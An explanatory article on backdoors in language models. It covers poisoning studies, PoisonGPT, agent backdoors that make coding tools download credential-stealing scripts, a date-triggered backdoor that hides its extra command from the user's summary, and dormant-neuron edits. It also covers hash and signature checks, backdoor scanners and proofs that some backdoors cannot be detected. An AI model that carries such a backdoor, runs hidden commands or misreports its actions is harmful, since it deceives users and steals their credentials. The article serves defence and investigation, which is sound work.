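A language model passes text through layers of computing units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the signals it receives by its weights, adds them up, and passes on the result. An attacker plants a backdoor by setting some weights so that certain neurons react to the trigger and push the model towards a chosen answer. Without the trigger, those neurons contribute very little and the model answers much as before. Researchers can work out what some neurons do, but nobody can determine all of a large model's behaviour from its weights.

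Developers usually test a model on a fixed set of questions and count the correct answers. This exposes a backdoor only if a question happens to contain the trigger. If the trigger is three words in a fixed order from a vocabulary of 20,000, there are eight trillion possibilities, and trying them all at a thousand prompts a second would take about 250 years. Some triggers are much easier to guess. If a backdoor activates only in a certain year, testers could find it by changing the date on the test machine, provided they also give the model the kind of task that the backdoor affects.

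### Backdoors planted as experiments

In 2023 the French company Mithril Security showed that altering a model may barely change its test score. For an experiment called PoisonGPT, it used a published editing method to replace one fact in GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. The altered model named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon but answered other questions normally. On ToxiGen, a benchmark for toxic language, its accuracy differed from the original's by only 0.1%. Mithril uploaded the altered model to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", a misspelling of EleutherAI. The company had an interest in the result because it was developing a product to certify where models come from. PoisonGPT had no secret trigger, so anyone who asked about the Moon landing could have noticed the change.

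Mithril edited the weights directly. An outsider can also influence them by publishing text that a developer later collects for training. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) examines how much text this takes. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, trained 72 models from scratch in four sizes and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a short trigger phrase.

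| Model size (number of weights) | Training text in the standard runs (tokens, or word pieces) | Share made up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

With 100 documents the backdoor was unreliable, but with 250 it worked in models of every size tested. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training text. If so, and if 250 documents were just enough for the smallest model, the largest would have needed about 5,400. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned the data for fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task.

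Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach a model, and the result may not hold for more complicated behaviour or much larger models. An attacker would also have to get the documents past the developer's filters. But so few poisoned documents would be hard for an investigator to find. If a typical document has 1,000 tokens, they made up about one in a million of the largest model's training tokens.

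*How abliterated models can get you pwned*, published by the security company ProjectDiscovery on 6 October 2026, describes an experiment with a more harmful backdoor. The experiment used an altered version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7.6 billion weights, running behind OpenAI's programming tool Codex CLI. When the user's request contained a chosen phrase, the model sent the tool a command to download and run a script that stole the project's passwords. This worked in all 50 tests with the phrase, and the model chose the correct action in all 50 tests without it. The final training run took about two and a half hours and cost about $8.

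Fifty correct answers don't prove that the model never misbehaves without the trigger. A model that misbehaved 5% of the time would pass all 50 tests about once in 13 attempts. But a user who ran the same tests would have no reason to suspect the model.

In an earlier trial with a smaller model, 15 altered examples among 1,500 made the backdoor work in 75 to 98% of tests, depending on the training run. The larger model was trained on 625 examples, of which 125 were altered. ProjectDiscovery considers this consistent with the finding by Souly and colleagues. The comparison is weak, because the number of altered examples rose about eightfold and the larger model also had a harder task.

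As with the false privacy filter, the attacker could change the script later, because the model contained only the script's web address. An investigator would also need a copy of the script from the time of the theft. The company claims that almost nothing in use today would detect such a model. That is plausible for tests of the model itself, but the theft still requires a download and an outgoing connection, which a network monitor could record or block.

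Other researchers have produced similar results. According to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, Katie Paxton-Fear of Manchester Metropolitan University needed ten poisoned examples and less than $100 to make a model write code that attackers could exploit. She found larger models easier to compromise. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada tried the process on five open-weight models with different architectures and called it alarmingly simple and reliable.

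*SilentCall* (2026) describes a backdoor that stays inactive until a chosen year. The model then adds a credential-stealing command alongside the one the user needs, and mentions only the legitimate work in its summary. Users who trust an agent often approve its commands automatically and read only the summary. An investigator should therefore start with the agent's command log, where the extra command would appear.

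### An edit to fewer than ten neurons

The most recent of these techniques needs no retraining. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), a paper by Microsoft researchers, describes an attack called Lazarus that uses dormant neurons, which rarely activate during normal use. The attacker changes their weights so that they respond to a trigger and make the model produce a command. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), fewer than ten neurons were enough, and the altered agents behaved normally in standard safety tests.

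To use Lazarus, an intruder needs write access to the stored weights, which they might get through a stolen account, a build pipeline or a storage system. Microsoft has not seen anyone use Lazarus in a real attack.

The technique may not require much expertise. ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* quotes Microsoft as saying that Claude Code, running Anthropic's Opus 4.5, "discovered most of this threat autonomously".

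### Finding the stage at which a model changed

Suppose a translation agency runs an open model on its own computers, and the model adds a link to a strange website whenever a text mentions a certain bank. Someone could have tampered with the training data, the fine-tuning, the conversion to a smaller format or the file on its way to the agency. Suppose also that the vendor published a signed list of hashes with the full-precision weights.

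The agency should first replace the chat template and settings with the vendor's own and reinstall the program that runs the model. A template can add hidden instructions, as the Mir2k models showed. If the link still appears, the weights are the most likely cause.

If the agency runs the full-precision weights, it can compare their hash with the one in the vendor's signed list. A match means that nobody altered the weights on the hub, during the download or on the agency's disk, provided that the signature is really the vendor's and the agency's program loads the file it checked. The agency can then rule out distribution and investigate what happened before March, because an intruder who changed the weights inside the vendor's systems before the signing would also produce a match.

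The agency probably runs a converted GGUF file, however, and then the hashes are harder to interpret.

| File | Start of hash |
|---|---|
| Vendor's full-precision weights, on the signed list | 7c1e |
| Agency's GGUF file | b940 |
| GGUF file in the converter's repository | b940 |
| Agency's own conversion of the vendor's weights | e2d7 |

The difference between 7c1e and b940 is not evidence of tampering, because even a legitimate conversion rewrites the whole file. The two matching b940 hashes show that the agency has the same file that the converter's repository now offers. Only the last hash, e2d7, tests the conversion itself, and its mismatch with b940 could have an innocent cause. Liu and Tsai found that an unrecorded compiler setting can be enough to change the result.

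If the agency obtains the missing details and its next conversion also gives b940, the converter worked faithfully from the inputs it declared. The cause then lies either before the conversion or in one of those inputs. One such input is the calibration text, which the software uses to decide how to round the weights. Converters often choose this text themselves, and repeating the conversion with the same text would reproduce any effect it has.

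If the files still differ, the agency can examine the differences, but this evidence is less reliable. Liu and Tsai tested statistical methods for separating harmless rounding differences from deliberate changes. The methods could miss changes scattered evenly over up to about 0.2% of the weights, or 16 million weights in a model with eight billion. They also missed a targeted edit to the part of the model that represents individual words. Liu and Tsai therefore recommend relying on an exact rebuild.

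The agency can also run the vendor's signed weights on the same text about the bank. It should do this many times, since language models usually choose their words partly at random. If the link appears, the behaviour was already there when the vendor signed. If it doesn't, this suggests that someone added the behaviour during conversion. However, an attacker can also design full-precision weights with a hidden backdoor that conversion activates, even without any tampering at that stage. The exact rebuild would then match, and whoever prepared the original weights would be responsible.

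The agency can't trace the behaviour much further without the vendor, which may have saved copies of the model during training. If the vendor has 64 copies in order and the behaviour persists once learned, it can test the middle one, discard the half that cannot contain the change and repeat. It needs six tests to find the first copy that adds the link. The vendor can then look for the name of the bank and the website in the data used just before that copy was saved. There is far less data to search if the copy dates from fine-tuning rather than the original training.

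Many vendors start from another company's model, and fine-tuning doesn't necessarily remove behaviour inherited from that model. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models with backdoors for *Sleeper Agents* and found that standard safety training left the hidden behaviour in place. The vendor in the example should therefore test its starting model as well. If the link appears there, the vendor's own training data may be clean.

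When the poisoned text came from the open web, there may be no break-in to find, because the attacker published a page and the vendor copied it. With a record of web addresses and download dates, the vendor could identify which site to examine, though the page may have changed since. If the search finds no suspicious text, someone may have edited the weights directly. To check, the vendor needs the access logs of the machines that stored the weights.

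### Signed models and their adoption

This kind of investigation is much easier if the vendor signed its original files. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) argues for signing models. In the open ecosystem it describes, an attacker can replace a model with something malicious, or a developer can train one with vulnerable software or on poisoned data, and users have little means of knowing. The paper proposes that publishers use Sigstore, the signing service described earlier, to sign their models and prove certain properties of the datasets they used.

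The two parts of the proposal address different attacks. A signature on the model helps against a replaced file, such as PoisonGPT's copy with the misspelt publisher name, provided the user knows whose signature to expect. It doesn't help against the 250 documents in the poisoning study, because the vendor would sign the poisoned model in good faith. A signed record of the training data could help there. If someone later discovered a poisoned dataset, investigators could look up which models had used it instead of asking every vendor. But the developer would still have to list its data honestly.

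The OpenSSF signing tool described earlier covers the first part, but little of the checking on the user's side is automatic. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that checking signatures at download remains a manual step even for NVIDIA's signed models. One exception is an add-on for Kubernetes, a system for running containers on many machines. The add-on, which Red Hat includes in one of its products, checks a model's signature before the program that serves the model starts. Administrators still have to mark the programs for which they want the check.

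Models also change more often after release than most software. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that users fine-tune them, attach adapters (small sets of extra weights) and sometimes combine several parts while the model is running. Ten adapters and five prompt templates give 50 possible configurations of one base model. The maker of each part can sign it, but somebody also has to decide which parts may run together.

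Liu and Tsai propose that whoever converts a model sign a list of everything that went into the converted file, including the hash of the source weights, the calibration data and the build settings. Anyone could then repeat the conversion and compare hashes. They also found a compiler setting that produced identical files on all the platforms they tested and made the model's predictions only about 0.06% worse by a common measure. The setting is not the default in llama.cpp, the software most people use for conversion.

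Only 19 of the 198 model descriptions in the sample named the software release used for the conversion, so an agency like the one in the example would usually have to guess the settings or ask whoever converted the model.

### Scanners that look for backdoors

A user without a trustworthy original has only the suspect model to examine. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) presents a method for checking such a model for backdoors. The method needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger or of what the backdoor does.

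The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) describes how the scanner works. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples, so the scanner first gets the model to reproduce memorised text. It then picks out unusual phrases and measures how the model reacts to each one. A real trigger draws most of the model's attention and makes the output much less random. Partial or approximate versions of a trigger often work, so the scanner doesn't need to recover the exact phrase. It returns a ranked list of candidates for a person to check.

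Microsoft claims a low false positive rate for the scanner and acknowledges that it works best when the trigger always leads to the same output. ProjectDiscovery's model, which always issued much the same command, should be easier to detect than Paxton-Fear's, which could write vulnerable code in many ways. The scanner may also be less effective on Lazarus. An attacker who edits neurons directly doesn't have to train the model on poisoned examples, so the model may have none to reproduce.

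*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents an academic scanner that searches for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. If an attacker has trained a model to give one fixed answer, the model predicts the rest of that answer with unusual confidence once it has the first few words. The scanner did better than five other methods in tests on 153 language models, which covered eight architectures and six kinds of attack. It too depends on the output being largely fixed.

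A test set of this size is large for the field but too small to show that a scanner would be practical for a whole hub. If a scanner examined n clean models without a single false alarm, then:

highest false alarm rate still consistent with the test ≈ 3 ÷ n

Even if all 153 models had been clean and the scanner had flagged none of them, its false alarm rate could still be almost 2%, at the usual 95% confidence level. On a hub with three million models, that would mean up to 60,000 false alarms. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean models, and measuring how often the scanner misses backdoors would require a separate set of backdoored models.

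Investigators can find hidden behaviour more easily when they have the training data as well as the model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only query the model, failed. The goal was a general tendency without a secret trigger, and four teams are a small sample, but the result suggests that investigators lose a lot when a vendor won't share its data.

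Someone investigating a model that has already misbehaved also knows what the backdoor does, whereas these scanners have to discover it. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* tests a similar situation, in which an outside auditor knows the attacker's aim and has the weights but not the training data. The agency in the example also has a request that produces the link, so it can repeat that request and remove one word at a time until the link disappears.

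The best evidence of edits like Lazarus comes from comparing the suspect weights with the original. Microsoft advises companies to do this before using a model and after every update. Normal fine-tuning changes many weights slightly, whereas an implanted neuron makes a large change in a few places. The PoisonGPT edit would probably stand out too, because the method Mithril used alters a single layer. ProjectDiscovery's backdoor came from fine-tuning, however, so it might be indistinguishable from ordinary fine-tuning.

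Microsoft also found that advanced AI agents could spot the unusual edits when asked to look for them. Kevin Kirkwood, head of security at Exabeam, objected that Microsoft's article gave no detection rates, false positive rates or costs. According to ITPro, he added that catching experimental edits does not show the method would work against an attacker who designs around it. That criticism is fair, since the pickle scanners described in the section on Hugging Face missed many files built to evade them.

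Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Microsoft researchers, told Help Net Security that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe". That was his judgement, but a narrower claim was proved mathematically in 2022, under stated assumptions.

### A proof that some backdoors can't be found

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories such as "approve" and "refuse", in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the altered model from an honestly trained one. For every such test:

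chance of flagging a backdoored model − chance of flagging an honest model ≈ 0

A scanner that raised a false alarm for 5% of honest models would therefore flag about 5% of the backdoored ones, so its alerts would not help tell the two apart. "Efficient" means that the scanner's running time does not grow explosively as the attacker uses longer keys. The proof does not rule out detection by a search that would take longer than the age of the universe.

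"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" first describes a backdoor that can be added to any classifier and that testers can't detect if they can only submit inputs and see the answers. The attacker adds a part that checks whether small details of the input form a valid digital signature. If they do, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Finding such an input without the attacker's secret key would require forging a signature, so the proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist. Most internet security relies on the same assumption. Someone who could read the model's internals might still notice the added part.

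The second result applies even to testers who have all the weights and the training data, but it is proved only for certain simple models. In one of these, the developer draws a large set of random numbers, leaves them fixed and trains only the last layer. A dishonest developer can draw the numbers from a slightly different distribution that creates a backdoor for anyone with the key. Telling the two distributions apart would require solving continuous learning with errors, a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is hard. The attack would not work if someone else chose the random numbers.

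The second proof does not extend to large language models, which are trained differently, and neither result shows that ordinary backdoors are undetectable. The attackers in the experiments above used simple phrases and dates as triggers, and Microsoft's scanner and BAIT both exploit traces that this kind of training tends to leave. A skilled attacker might avoid leaving them, so the theorem is a good reason not to treat a clean scan as a guarantee that a model has no backdoor.

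The theorem also assumes that the tester has only one model to examine. A user with the honest original can compare hashes and see that the file has changed, however well the attacker has hidden the backdoor. If an attacker has used the backdoor and the victim logged the input, an investigator can resubmit that input and reproduce the misbehaviour. In the first construction, this would prove the backdoor exists but would not give the investigator the key needed to trigger it with a different input.
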